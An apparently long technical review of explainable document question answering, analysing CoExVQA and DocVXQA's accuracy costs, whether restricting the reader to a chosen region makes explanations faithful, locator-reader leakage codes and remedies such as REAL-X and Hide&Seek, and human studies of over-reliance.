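In the best DocVQA run, most of the loss comes from entirely wrong answers and very little from slips in a digit or letter. Of the 4,955 answers, 40% scored at least 0.75, 8% scored between 0.5 and 0.75, and 52% scored zero. Correcting every answer in the middle group would have raised the average score by only 0.03.

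Average coverage was 0.70 for the good answers and 0.13 for the wrong ones, which again suggests that accuracy is lost in the locator. The boxes were also smaller relative to the answer when the model was right (12.9 times the answer's size, compared with 24.3 when it was wrong). Indrehus and colleagues conclude that the model gives tighter explanations when it answers correctly, but this ratio also depends on the length of the answer. A box of the same size has a much higher ratio around a page number than around a full address, so the ratio may be higher for wrong answers because more of those questions have short answers.

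### Resolution, baselines and missing questions

The unrestricted Pix2Struct used eight times as many patches as CoExVQA. *Pix2Struct* (Lee, Joshi and colleagues, 2022) scales each image to fit as many 16-by-16-pixel patches as possible within the limit. With 512 patches, a letter-sized page shrinks to roughly 320 by 410 pixels, and a line of 10-point type is about 5 pixels high, compared with about 15 pixels with 4,096 patches. Lee and colleagues found that performance was extremely sensitive to resolution, with clearly diminishing returns only after about a million pixels, or 4,096 patches.

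This handicap mostly affects the locator. Cropping enlarges the chosen region before the reader sees it, but the locator has to choose that region from a page on which ordinary print is barely legible. Part of the accuracy loss that seems to come from the restriction is therefore probably due to the blurred page. The run with very large boxes supports this, because its reader could see most answers and much of the page but still scored only 0.40 with 512 patches. An unrestricted model at that resolution might not do much better than CoExVQA. Giving the locator 4,096 patches would make the comparison fairer.

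The baseline of 0.77 also seems to come from a larger model than the one CoExVQA uses. CoExVQA and DocVXQA both build on the base version of Pix2Struct, which has 282 million parameters. Lee and colleagues report 0.721 for that version and 0.766 for the large version, which has 1.3 billion. Against a baseline of 0.72, the net loss for CoExVQA on DocVQA is 0.29 instead of 0.34. Against the 0.68 that Souibgui and colleagues report for the unrestricted base model, it is 0.25. Their lower figure may come from using fewer patches, since DocVXQA used 1,024.

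CoExVQA's score also leaves out the questions without a matched box. *Efficient End-to-End Visual Document Understanding with Rationale Distillation* (2023) lists 5,349 questions in the DocVQA validation set, 394 more than Indrehus and colleagues scored. With those questions included, CoExVQA's ANLS would be 0.40 if it had failed on all of them and 0.47 if it had answered them all perfectly. The true figure is probably near the lower end, because the omitted questions are likely to be among the hardest. The same calculation puts the true-region score between 0.81 and 0.88, so the omission exaggerates the advantage of a correct crop, but the advantage remains when the omitted questions are counted.

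None of these corrections removes the loss on DocVQA, but together they make its size uncertain. They matter less on invoices, where both studies report 0.92 for the unrestricted model, although the difference in patches remains.

### Data, backbone and labels

Indrehus and colleagues conclude from the better results on invoices that the trade-off between explainability and performance improves with dataset size. PFL-DocVQA is about six times as large as DocVQA. But one of their experiments suggests that size is not the main reason. They trained the large version of Pix2Struct on a random 20% of the PFL-DocVQA training data, only slightly more than DocVQA provides. It scored 0.75 on invoices, with a coverage of 0.72. The same version scored 0.48 on DocVQA, with a coverage of 0.39.

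The amounts of training data are similar, so the kind of document accounts for most of the difference. Invoices resemble one another, and the questions about them ask for only a few fields. A locator can learn that totals tend to be at the bottom right and use this even when the print is too blurred to read. DocVQA's letters, forms and tables offer fewer such shortcuts.

A larger backbone raises CoExVQA's score but doesn't bring it closer to the unrestricted model's. Going from the base to the large version of Pix2Struct raised CoExVQA's DocVQA score from 0.43 to 0.48 and the unrestricted score from 0.72 to 0.77, so the gap stayed just under 0.3. Indrehus and colleagues also tried enlarging only the part that predicts the box, but neither of the two bigger versions beat the smallest.

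The 200 hand-drawn training boxes raised ANLS as much as switching to a backbone more than four times the size, though that gain comes from a single run. De Grandis and colleagues have stronger evidence that training on better labels can improve a locator. Training Qwen3-VL-8B on their data raised its F1 for locating evidence on DocVQA questions from 14.6 to 75.3 out of 100, but lowered its answer accuracy from 67.7% to 61.9%. A separate reader could avoid that loss. However, the questions in their study all have one clear piece of evidence, and a locator would do worse on an unfiltered set.

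### The cost in computing

When Indrehus and colleagues ran the cropping version on a single GPU, the second pass through the encoder added about a third of a second per question, nearly doubling the time per answer. Training time also doubled, from 6,218 to 12,729 seconds for each pass through the data.

The doubling assumes that both models use the same number of patches. Indrehus and colleagues point out that CoExVQA uses an eighth as many as the unrestricted Pix2Struct in their comparison. But CoExVQA encodes two images of 512 patches each, so it processes a quarter as many in total. Raising the locator to 4,096 patches would remove that reduction.

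Lee and colleagues' base model processes 62 documents per second at full resolution on their hardware, and their large model processes 20. The large model therefore triples the processing time and raises ANLS by about 0.05. Re-encoding doubles the time and lowers accuracy, but the evidence region is known.

Post-hoc maps need more computation per explanation. AnswerMap takes 16 runs, and occlusion on an 8-by-8 grid takes 65. But a company can compute these maps for only the answers it wants to check, whereas a hard restriction adds a second pass to every answer. If the company checks fewer than about one answer in 16, AnswerMap would take less computation in total.

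### Questions that need more than one region

CoExVQA's single box works for "What is the invoice number?" but not for "How much higher is this month's total than last month's?" The two totals may be far apart or even in different documents, so one box can't cover both.

Sums that the page doesn't print are difficult for a different reason. The training labels come from searching the page for the answer, so questions about these sums drop out of training and the locator never learns to handle them. This happens even when one box could show all the evidence, such as a box around the column when someone asks what three line items cost together.

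Some questions have no evidence region. To answer "Has anyone signed this invoice?" with "no", a reader must see every place a signature could be. An empty box shows only that there is no signature inside it. The same applies when the correct answer is that the document doesn't contain the information.

These cases are common outside DocVQA. About 54% of Yu and colleagues' questions need more than one region, and 20% need more than one page. According to De Grandis and colleagues, 25.5% of questions in SlideVQA, a dataset about presentation slides, involve arithmetic. Their pipeline requires one clear region on one page. It kept only 276 of roughly 1,000 questions from MMLongBench-Doc, a benchmark of long documents, though it removed some for other reasons, such as answers that appear in several places.

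A hard restriction can use several boxes. DocVXQA keeps up to three, and Yu and colleagues let models choose any number. Several boxes solve the geometric problem, but the locator then has to find every piece of evidence, and a comparison of amounts fails if one is missed. Long documents add the risk of choosing the wrong page, a mistake from which a restricted reader could not recover. In *ExStrucTiny* (2026), a benchmark for extracting information from documents, the best model identified the right page only 84.3% of the time.

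### The distance to stronger models

Both restricted models build on networks that are small and old by current standards, with 0.2 to 1.3 billion parameters. On DocVQA, DocVXQA scores 0.54 with its usual three boxes and 0.60 with up to 100, and CoExVQA scores 0.48 with the large backbone. Systems that used OCR had already scored 0.85 and 0.87 in Lee and colleagues' 2022 comparison. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the open model that Hormazábal and colleagues used for EaGERS, scored 0.83 from the whole page. Much of the gap between the restricted models and modern document readers is therefore unrelated to the restriction.

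EaGERS matched that score with part of the page blacked out, but its visible regions may have covered up to half of the page, so a strong model could still lose accuracy when it has to choose specific regions. Yu and colleagues cropped the pages to the boxes each model chose and gave the crops to Qwen3.5-27B, so that only the choice of region differed. Qwen3.5-27B answered 69.7% of the questions correctly from the full evidence pages, 41.2% with boxes from GPT-5.2, and 19.3% with boxes from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

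Those two models had no special training for the task, and newer models may locate evidence better. Training helped GLM-4.6V-Flash, an open model. Using its boxes, the reader answered 35.9% of questions correctly before the model was trained on Yu and colleagues' data and 52.8% afterwards. The second figure was the best result for any locator they tested, but it was still 17 points below the same reader's accuracy with the whole page.

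## Does reading only the chosen region make the explanation faithful?

A hard restriction comes with a guarantee that needs no experiment to confirm. Let $L$ be the locator, $R$ the reader, and $x_{\hat b}$ what remains of the page $x$ after the model masks or crops it to the box $\hat b$. For a question $q$, the model computes

$$\hat b = L(x,q), \qquad \hat y = R(x_{\hat b},\, q).$$

The answer $\hat y$ depends only on the question, the region and what the reader learned in training. If someone rewrites half of an invoice and the locator still passes on exactly the same pixels, the answer stays the same, as long as the reader writes without random choices, as CoExVQA's does. No post-hoc heatmap guarantees that the answer will stay the same when pixels outside the highlighted area change.

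Indrehus and colleagues go further and call CoExVQA's heatmap and box a faithful reflection of the model's reasoning. The guarantee covers only the step from the region to the answer, so it doesn't support this claim. The reader may be able to produce the answer without the region. The locator takes the whole page as input, and the box doesn't show why it chose that region. The choice of region can also encode the answer, in which case the region's content hardly matters.

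### Answers from memory

CoExVQA correctly answered the question "What does AMA stand for?" with "American Medical Association" and drew its box in the right place. Anyone who checks the box will find those words, but this does not show that the model read them. If it had learned the abbreviation in training, it could have answered from the question alone. The same doubt applies to a question about what greatly reduces serious risks to health according to the Surgeon General's warning. CoExVQA answered "quitting smoking", which is part of a standard warning on American cigarette packets, and many DocVQA pages come from the tobacco industry.

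The reader can also fill in what the box cuts off. On a slip signed "Chris", the box missed the upper part of the signature, and the model still gave the right name. The lower halves of the letters may have been enough, or the reader may have completed a familiar name from a few strokes. Filling in missing text is useful when the guess is right, but it could also produce an amount like the "$1,000.00" that CoExVQA gave for a region with no readable text.

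A tester can look for memorized answers by running the reader again with a blank region, written $\varnothing$, and comparing the probabilities it gives to its original answer $y$:

$$\Delta = \log R(y \mid x_{\hat b}, q) - \log R(y \mid \varnothing, q).$$

If "American Medical Association" has a probability of 0.95 with the region and 0.90 without it, $\Delta$ is only 0.05, so the reader hardly needed the page. If "$180,000" has a probability of 0.95 with the region and 0.00001 without it, $\Delta$ is 11.5, so the region must have supplied something essential.

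A small $\Delta$ doesn't prove that the reader ignored the print, because the answer could have been available from both memory and the print. A tester can distinguish between these sources by editing the region. If the tester changes "Medical" to "Marketing" and the reader still answers "American Medical Association", the answer came from memory.

The blank-region test doesn't detect when the region itself triggers a memorised answer. Suppose someone asks for a supplier's email address and the locator crops the supplier's logo. The reader identifies the supplier from the logo and outputs an address memorised in training. With a blank region it fails, so $\Delta$ is large even though the crop doesn't contain the address. This is realistic, since Tito and colleagues' model could name some familiar providers when the name was no longer on the page. A person can catch this case by checking the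 crop for the address.

### Why the locator chose that region

Suppose the locator finds "$180,000" by its label, "Total due", and draws a box around the number alone. The label mattered as much as the digits, because without it the locator might have chosen the subtotal. But the label isn't in the region, so the explanation leaves it out.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, prove that training can favour such omissions. They call an input a control flow feature if it determines which other inputs matter but plays no further part in the answer. For example, the heading "Credit note" is a control flow feature if it only determines whether the model should read the refund line or the total. A locator can read the heading and pass on only the line it chooses. If training penalises large selections, this scores better than passing on the heading as well.

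Jethani and colleagues tested this on three artificial datasets in which the sign of one number determined which of the other numbers produced the label. That number mattered in every example, but locators trained jointly with their readers selected it in only 24% to 62% of cases. They attribute even those selections to incomplete training, or to a fixed quota that left room for an extra feature.

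In a document model, some of this is intended. The locator is supposed to find the line that answers the question, and the reader to copy it. CoExVQA's heatmap is meant to supply the missing reason for the choice of box, but it can do so only if that choice depends on the heatmap.

### Erasing parts of CoExVQA's heatmap

Indrehus and colleagues tested this dependence inside the trained model by changing the heatmap just before the gating step. They treated patches in the top 70% of both CoExVQA's heatmap and the retriever's as relevant to the question. They then set the heatmap to zero on either these aligned patches or all the others. In a second version, they also erased the embeddings of the zeroed patches. In both versions, the model then predicted a box and answered as usual.

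| Patches erased | Heatmap only: exact match | ANLS | Heatmap and embeddings: exact match | ANLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 0.433 | 33.5% | 0.433 |
| Aligned, each with a 50% chance | 32.8% | 0.424 | 32.8% | 0.426 |
| Aligned, each with a 90% chance | 28.9% | 0.387 | 25.7% | 0.346 |
| All aligned | 28.1% | 0.375 | 17.5% | 0.254 |
| All others | 32.3% | 0.423 | 35.7% | 0.457 |

They conclude that the model is faithful to the heatmap, because erasing the aligned part lowers accuracy and erasing the rest does little harm. They acknowledge that the gate is not a strict bottleneck but say the model has learned to depend on the heatmap anyway.

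CoExVQA's choice of box depends only partly on the heatmap. With the whole aligned part of the heatmap set to zero, the model keeps 84% of its accuracy (28.1 out of 33.5). If the heatmap were the main reason for the choice, erasing that part should have misplaced far more boxes. This agrees with the earlier gate experiment, in which training without heatmap targets produced boxes that were almost as good.

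Besides removing information, setting the heatmap to zero misdirects the locator, because a zero in the gate's input marks a patch as irrelevant. Some of the loss may also come from giving the gate a heatmap unlike any in its training data. A more informative test would replace the heatmap with the one for a different question about the same page. If the model were asked for the total but given the heatmap for the invoice date, a locator that relied on the heatmap would move its box towards the date.

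Erasing the embeddings as well lowers the score much more, but this is little evidence about the heatmap, because losing the features for most of the relevant print would hurt any locator, with or without a heatmap. More surprisingly, the model still gets 17.5% of answers exactly right, about half its usual score. The encoder has already mixed information across the page before the embeddings are erased, so the remaining ones probably contain traces of the erased text. The locator may also have learned where certain answers usually appear.

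The two groups of patches also differ in ways other than relevance. Two sets that each contain 70% of the patches must overlap on at least 40% of the page, so the aligned area is large. The remaining patches include the border, which Indrehus and colleagues had set to zero in the retriever's heatmap. If the border is 7% wide on each side, it covers about a quarter of the page, and most of it is blank. The test therefore partly compares erasing print with erasing empty paper. Erasing random printed patches of equal total area would show how much of the effect comes from relevance to the question.

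Accuracy rose from 33.5% to 35.7% when Indrehus and colleagues erased both the heatmap and the embeddings outside the aligned area. This gain of about 106 answers out of 4,955 suggests that irrelevant patches had been causing the model to misplace some boxes. Indrehus and colleagues take it as evidence that the model correctly identifies those patches as uninformative, but a locator that already ignored them would not have improved when they were erased. The test also used the retriever's heatmap to choose what to erase, so part of the improvement comes from information that CoExVQA doesn't normally have when it answers.

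The heatmap is a useful clue to how CoExVQA chose its box, but it can't fully explain the choice. Someone who sees "Total due" highlighted can't conclude that the model would have chosen another line if the label had said "Deposit". To find out, they would have to change the label and run the model again.

### A box can be a code for the answer

Suppose the question is "Has this invoice been paid?", and paid invoices carry a stamp in the middle of the page. The locator and reader train together and are rewarded only for correct answers and small regions. The locator learns to recognise the stamp, keeping a blank strip at the top of the page if the invoice is paid and a blank strip at the bottom if it isn't. The reader learns to answer yes or no from the strip's position.

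| What the locator finds | Region it keeps | What the region contains | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "PAID" stamp | Top strip | Blank paper | Yes |
| No stamp | Bottom strip | Blank paper | No |

The model can answer every question correctly even when the chosen regions are strips of blank paper. This is called leakage, in which the locator works out the answer and passes information about it to the reader through the choice of region rather than the region's content.

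Such a model would pass several tests of a good explanation. Moving the strip from top to bottom changes the answer, so the answer depends on the explanation. The strip is also sufficient, since the reader gives the same answer when it receives only the strip. The hard restriction also holds, because no pixel from outside the strip reaches the reader.

The chain rule for mutual information separates the two routes by which a region can inform the reader. With $S$ for the choice of region, $X_S$ for its content and $Y$ for the correct answer,

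$$I(Y;\,S, X_S) = I(Y;\,S) + I(Y;\,X_S \mid S).$$

If half of the invoices are paid, the choice of strip carries one bit of information and the blank paper adds none. A positive first term isn't always a fault, because a locator that selects real evidence also bases its choice on the page. On a paid invoice, it would draw a box around the stamp. The box's position would itself suggest a yes, but unlike with the blank strip, a person could check the answer by looking at the stamp.

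Jethani and colleagues prove that a code like this can be the best solution to the training problem. Suppose a task has $K$ possible labels and $D$ input features, and the input fully determines the label. If $K \le D$ and training penalises every additional selected feature, the optimum selects at most one feature per example. The locator predicts the label and encodes it by selecting the feature assigned to that label. On a page of 512 patches, it could encode up to 512 answers by selecting a single patch, whatever was printed there.

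Their experiments on handwritten digits show that training can produce such codes. L2X, a joint method from 2018, classified 96.0% of digits correctly while its locator selected only one of 784 pixels. No single pixel contains enough information to identify a digit, so the pixel's position must have encoded the answer.

To measure how informative the selections were without the code, they trained a separate reader on randomly masked images. Each pixel had a 50% chance of staying visible, independently of the image:

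$$\max_\eta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\;\mathbb{E}_{r \sim \text{Bernoulli}(0.5)}\bigl[\log q_\eta\bigl(y \mid m(x,r)\bigr)\bigr].$$

Here $r$ is the random mask, $m(x,r)$ is the masked image and $q_\eta$ is the separate reader. Since the masks have nothing to do with the label, this reader can't learn a code. The researchers then gave it the regions that each locator had chosen. INVASE is another joint method. BASE-X and REAL-X are the researchers' own systems and share a training procedure, but only BASE-X trains its reader on the locator's choices.

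| Method | Accuracy with its own reader | Accuracy with the separate reader |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, 11.4% is close to chance. The separate reader was trained on few nearly empty images, which could lower its scores for very small selections. This hardly matters for L2X, because no reader could identify digits well from the value of one pixel.

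The same thing happened with chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X scored 75.0% with its own reader but 54.0% with the separate one. Two radiologists ranked the selections for 50 of the X-rays by whether they showed enough to make the diagnosis. REAL-X's average rank was 1.08, where 1 is best, and the best joint method's was 2.29.

The keep-and-retrain test, which retrains a reader on the selected regions, would not reveal the problem, because the new reader could learn the code from the training images and score just as well.

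### What masking and cropping let through

The strips at the top and bottom can work as a code for yes and no because the reader's input shows their position. Masking preserves this information, since the visible region stays in place on an otherwise blank page. If the strips are cropped instead, both become the same blank image, and the reader can no longer distinguish the two answers.

A masked box could encode roughly 16 bits, while a yes/no answer needs only one. A letter-sized page of 512 patches is about 20 patches wide and 25 high. If the edges of a box could fall only between patches, there would be 210 choices for the left and right edges and 325 for the top and bottom, which makes 68,250 different boxes.

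Cropping still reveals the shape of the box. A wide strip could mean yes and a tall one no, even if both contained only blank paper. With the same grid there are at most 500 combinations of width and height, or 9 bits. Pix2Struct enlarges a crop without changing its proportions, so a blank crop would reveal its shape but not its original size. If the crop contains print, the size of the letters shows how much Pix2Struct enlarged it.

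The region's content can also serve as a code. The locator could select the supplier's address for paid invoices and the page number for unpaid ones. Cropping can't prevent this, because the reader needs the content to answer. A person would notice that a page number isn't evidence of payment, but might miss a code that used two equally plausible lines of the invoice.

A long, unpredictable answer is harder to encode in the position of a box. A six-digit amount has a million possible values and takes about 20 bits to encode, more than the position of one box provides on this grid. The locator would also have to read the amount and reliably convert it into coordinates. Leakage is therefore a greater concern for yes/no questions, dates and other cases with few likely answers than for totals.

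The results of CoExVQA's cropping version suggest that it mostly reads its answers from the box. On average, its boxes cover far more of the true answer when the model is right than when it is wrong. If the box were mainly a code for the answer, the model could be right without the box containing the answer. Some correct answers may still come from boxes that miss the evidence, and those would be the best cases to check for leakage and memorized answers.

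### Whether the answer loss reaches the locator

A code is most likely to develop when training can reward the locator for any choice that helps the reader, regardless of what the chosen region contains. DocVXQA allows this because Souibgui and colleagues use a soft mask during training, and the loss on the final answer can adjust that mask directly. The penalty for departing from the retriever's heatmap discourages an arbitrary code but doesn't rule it out.

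The answer loss can train CoExVQA's box coordinates directly only if the crop changes smoothly as the box moves. An ordinary crop is cut at whole pixels, so moving an edge by a hundredth of a pixel usually leaves the crop unchanged, and the gradient is zero. A crop that blends neighbouring pixels at its edges would let the gradient reach the coordinates.

The answer loss affects the locator indirectly in either case, because both passes use the same encoder. Training the encoder to read crops better also changes the embeddings from which the locator predicts its box, so the locator and reader are not fully separate in the standard version. The Donut version avoids this by freezing the encoder.

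The indirect route is a poor way to develop a code because it lets the reader adapt to the boxes it receives but doesn't reward the locator for choosing boxes that signal the answer. The box losses also train the locator to choose the place where OCR found the answer, so they would heavily penalize a box in a blank margin. These OCR-based labels probably protect against leakage better than the hard restriction does.

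EaGERS trains neither the part that chooses the cells nor the model that answers from the masked page, so the two cannot jointly learn a code in which an unusual choice of cells carries meaning.

### How a poor choice can reinforce itself

Joint training can also settle on weak evidence without the locator and reader developing a code. Suppose a model has to judge whether invoices are overdue. It could reach 95% accuracy from the due date but only 60% from the supplier's slogan, which is slightly informative because some suppliers' customers tend to pay late. Early in training, the locator happens to pick the slogan on nine pages out of ten. The reader soon reaches 60% accuracy on slogans but is still at 50%, or chance, on due dates, which it rarely receives. The locator is then rewarded for picking the slogan even more often, so the reader trains on due dates even less.

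Mo Yu and colleagues analysed this failure in 2021 and called it interlocking. Let $\pi$ be the share of pages on which the locator picks the due date, and let $\ell_D(p)$ and $\ell_S(p)$ be the losses of a reader $p$ on due dates and slogans. With the best available reader for each value of $\pi$, the loss is

$$J(\pi) = \min_p\,\bigl[\pi\,\ell_D(p) + (1-\pi)\,\ell_S(p)\bigr].$$

For any one reader, the expression in brackets is a straight line in $\pi$. The minimum of many such lines curves downwards towards both ends, so each end can be a low point. Training that moves downhill in small steps can then stop at "always the slogan", although "always the due date" is much better. If the reader could make the best possible use of both kinds of evidence at every step, $J$ would be a straight line with only one low end, and training would avoid this problem.

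Their remedy adds a second reader that receives the whole input with soft weights. Training penalises the locator when the two readers' predictions differ. If the soft reader learns to use the due date, this penalty pushes the locator to stop picking the slogan. CoExVQA has a simpler protection for printed answers, since it trains the locator on box labels whether or not the reader can use the labelled region yet.

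Wei Liu and colleagues described a related problem in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025). Selection can create a false correlation even when the full dataset has none. Suppose 200 invoices carry a recycling logo, and 100 of them are paid. The logo is useless as evidence. But if the locator happens to select it on 80 of the paid invoices and 20 of the unpaid ones, the reader gets 100 crops of the logo, and 80 of them have the answer "paid":

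$$P(\text{paid} \mid \text{logo}) = \frac{100}{200} = 0.5, \qquad P(\text{paid} \mid \text{logo selected}) = \frac{80}{80+20} = 0.8.$$

The reader then learns that the logo means "paid", which rewards the locator for selecting it even more consistently on paid invoices. Cropping doesn't prevent this, because the logo is inside the region the reader sees. Testing on new pages may not reveal the problem, since the same locator chooses the regions and reproduces the correlation.

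Liu's team look for such correlations with an attacker, a third network that searches each input for a piece that makes the reader give the wrong label. On an unpaid invoice, the attacker might select the logo because it alone makes the reader answer "paid". The team then train the reader to favour no label when given such a piece. The method outperformed recent alternatives on text and graph classification, but neither task involves reading an answer from a page.

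### Training the reader without a code

REAL-X prevents codes by training its reader only on random selections, just as the separate reader used for testing is trained. The locator then learns to find small regions from which this reader can predict the label. Because the locator's choices don't affect the reader's training, the reader can't learn to treat a blank strip at the top of the page as a yes. This independence should also prevent interlocking and selection-created correlations.

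The protection makes prediction harder because the reader must handle any combination of visible features, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of the input. REAL-X classified 93.8% of digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for a model given the full image. On the artificial datasets it always selected the control flow feature, but up to 11% of its selections were irrelevant, compared with at most 3% for INVASE.

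Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, keep joint training but change what replaces the hidden features. Most methods use a fixed value such as zero, which the reader can recognise as a signal. Hide&Seek replaces each hidden feature with a random value from the same feature in the data. A mask value $m_j$ between 0 and 1 sets how much of feature $x_j$ survives:

$$z_j = m_j x_j + (1-m_j)\,\hat x_j,$$

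where $\hat x_j$ is the random value and $z_j$ is what the reader receives. Training starts with little pressure to hide features and increases it gradually, so the reader can first learn which ones help.

Suppose the answer is "yes" whenever an account balance is above zero, and half of all accounts have a positive balance. If hidden balances become blanks, the locator can hide every negative balance and the reader can treat a blank as "no". Accuracy stays at 100%, although the explanation omits the only relevant figure half of the time. If hidden balances are instead replaced with random balances from other accounts, half of the replacements are positive, and the reader wrongly answers "yes" to those. Hiding every negative balance then lowers accuracy to 75%.

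Ellinson and colleagues call an input like this balance a switch feature, because only the range it falls in matters. They prove that with blanks, a locator and reader can omit a switch feature at least as often as it falls in its most common range, without losing accuracy. In their artificial datasets that is 50% of the time. Four methods produced these results on the three datasets with a switch feature:

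| Method | Switch feature selected | Relevant features selected | Typical run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide&Seek | 100% | 97–99% | 5 seconds |
| REAL-X | 100% | 88–98% | 76 seconds |
| INVASE | about 51% | 83–90% | 79 minutes |
| L2X | about 58% | 44–53% | 3 seconds |

INVASE's rate is almost exactly what the theory predicts for a code. Its failure to always select the switch feature explains nearly all of its shortfall, because it would otherwise have found at least 99.8% of the relevant features.

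The method did less well on real credit card records with artificial labels, where many features are strongly correlated. It had the best overall scores on the three tasks with a switch feature, but on one task without a switch it found only 67% of the relevant features, compared with INVASE's 100%. With the real labels, it predicted defaults about as well as INVASE.

The theoretical protection is also weaker than Ellinson and colleagues suggest. They argue that leakage is impossible if the replacements follow the distribution of the hidden features given the visible ones, because the reader's input then looks like ordinary data. But their proof assumes a fixed set of hidden features, while a locator chooses the set based on the data. In the account example, 75% of the balances that reach the reader are positive, compared with 50% in the original data, so the input doesn't look ordinary.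 They acknowledge this difficulty for a related replacement method, but it affects their main argument too. The experiments show only that random replacements can remove the advantage of using codes.

Neither method transfers directly to documents. Filling hidden patches with random patches from other pages would break up lines of print, so the reader could easily tell which patches were original. An image generator could fill the gaps more convincingly, but it would add invented amounts beside the real one. The reader would then have to find the real amount again, which defeats the purpose of selecting it.

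REAL-X's approach is easier to adapt. A developer could train the reader on crops chosen without regard to the answer, including many that miss it, and train it to output "not found" when the crop doesn't contain the answer. A blank strip would then produce "not found" instead of "yes". The same training would make the reader less likely to answer from memory, if the "not found" examples include questions like "What does AMA stand for?" with crops that don't show the full name.

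## Do region explanations help people judge answers?

Someone checking an invoice total mainly wants to know whether the figure is right, and cares less about how the model found it. Testing whether a region explanation helps them judge this requires experiments with people, which DocVXQA and CoExVQA both report.

### Ratings of DocVXQA's masks

Souibgui and colleagues recruited 42 people who did not know the details of their method. For each of ten documents, participants saw a question, the correct answer and four masked versions of the page. They rated each version from 1 to 5 on context (how confident they would be answering from the masked page alone) and clarity (whether it showed all the necessary information and nothing else). The page shares below are averages for the same settings on DocVQA.

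| Mask | Page kept | Context | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention (0.50) | 4% | 2.26 | 2.34 |
| Raw attention (0.25) | 8% | 2.90 | 2.75 |
| ColPali heatmap | 23% | 3.97 | 3.02 |
| DocVXQA | 23% | 4.49 | 3.56 |

The attention masks were at a disadvantage because they showed so little of the page. ColPali's heatmap is the fairer comparison, and 12 people compared it with DocVXQA's masks on 21 questions each. They preferred DocVXQA's masks in 163 of 252 trials (64.7%), and every participant chose them more often than the heatmap. The preference is probably real, but participants still preferred the heatmap in more than a third of the trials.

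Neither study tested whether the masks help people judge answers. The participants who rated the masks already knew the correct answer, and a page showing only "$180,000" looks sufficient to someone who knows that this is the total. The clarity question also asked whether the mask fully explained the model's reasoning, which participants could not observe. Their ratings therefore measure how plausible the masks seemed. Souibgui and colleagues conclude that their method increases trust, but more trust is a doubtful benefit when the model gets well under half of DocVQA answers exactly right.

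### Judging CoExVQA's answers

Indrehus and colleagues came closer to the practical question by including wrong predictions. Each of 17 volunteers judged 12 examples, for a total of 204 judgements. For the first six, they saw the model's answer with its heatmap and box, and decided whether the answer was right. For the other six, they had to work out the model's answer from the heatmap and box. Each set of six contained four correct predictions and two wrong ones.

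| Task | Model right (68 judgements) | Model wrong (34 judgements) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the model's answer correctly | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Recover the right answer from the explanation | 0.88 | 0.15 |

In the first task, people accepted only about 3 of the 34 wrong answers. But no group worked without explanations, so the box may not be the reason. The default display draws the box on the full page, so participants could have read the text themselves. The scores of Mathew and colleagues' volunteers showed that people are good at this. Indrehus and colleagues also report no response times, so it is unclear whether the box saved effort.

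A bigger weakness is that each rate for wrong predictions is based on just two examples. If one of them had an empty box, almost anyone would have spotted the error. Recruiting more volunteers without adding more examples wouldn't fix this.

Indrehus and colleagues interpret the fall from 0.88 to 0.15 as evidence that the explanations are useful without creating false confidence. Participants' confidence did fall, from 6.4 to 3.35 out of 7. However, the 0.15 figure means that a bad box rarely helps anyone find the right answer. It can warn a clerk that something is wrong, but the clerk then has to search the page.

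Participants read in the instructions that the model writes its answer using only what is inside the box. This is true, but participants may have partly repeated it when rating faithfulness, so those ratings are hard to interpret. Even so, they gave only 4.76 out of 7 to the statement that the highlighted regions matched what the model relied on. They found the box helpful for checking answers (6 out of 7) but were lukewarm about whether the heatmap matched where they would look (3.71).

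They also said they would double-check answers even when the evidence looked strong (5.76), which Indrehus and colleagues cite as a sign that the explanations don't cause blind trust. But volunteers' survey answers are weak evidence of whether a clerk will still double-check after processing 200 invoices in a day.

### The cost of checking

Over-reliance means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. Many experiments have found that explanations leave over-reliance unchanged or make it worse. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of being right. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

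They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to pick a maze's true exit from four candidates. A simulated AI suggested an exit, usually with 80% accuracy. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. The path crossed a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

The highlighted path did not detectably change over-reliance on small and medium mazes, but reduced it on the largest ones (50 by 50 cells). Written directions ("left, up, right") were harder to follow and worked no better than no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. Over-reliance also fell when the researchers raised the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents.

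Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue more generally that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They list 29 experiments and check whether people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. This happened in all five experiments where Fok and Weld judged that the explanations allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, the AI's answer and confidence score were enough to produce the same result without an explanation. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were known, so the pattern is suggestive but not an independent test of their theory.

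A region on a page can meet their condition. In one of their examples, the question is where Albert Einstein was born, and a highlighted sentence from a trusted source confirms the answer "Ulm". Highlighted words in a film review can't confirm that the review is positive, because the rest may be negative. A box around an invoice total can confirm the answer, as the sentence about Einstein does, as long as the person can also read the label.

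The box saves more effort when the answer is harder to find. A clerk can often find the total on a short DocVQA page in seconds, so these pages may resemble the small mazes. A box should help much more with a forty-page contract, but neither document team tested its model on long documents.

Fok and Weld also consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision, which challenges a main reason for restricting the reader. If a box leads the clerk to the right line, it doesn't matter whether the model used that line. The restriction is more useful when the box is wrong. CoExVQA's wrong answers usually come with boxes that miss the evidence, so a clerk who rejects an answer because of a bad box will usually be right. A model that sees the whole page can give a correct answer with a wrong citation, which might lead the clerk to reject the answer.

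### Showing evidence without defending the answer

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with the comparison group that the CoExVQA study lacks. The 162 participants checked answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about wildlife research. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw only three passages from it, and the third saw only an explanation from a language model prompted to justify the answer.

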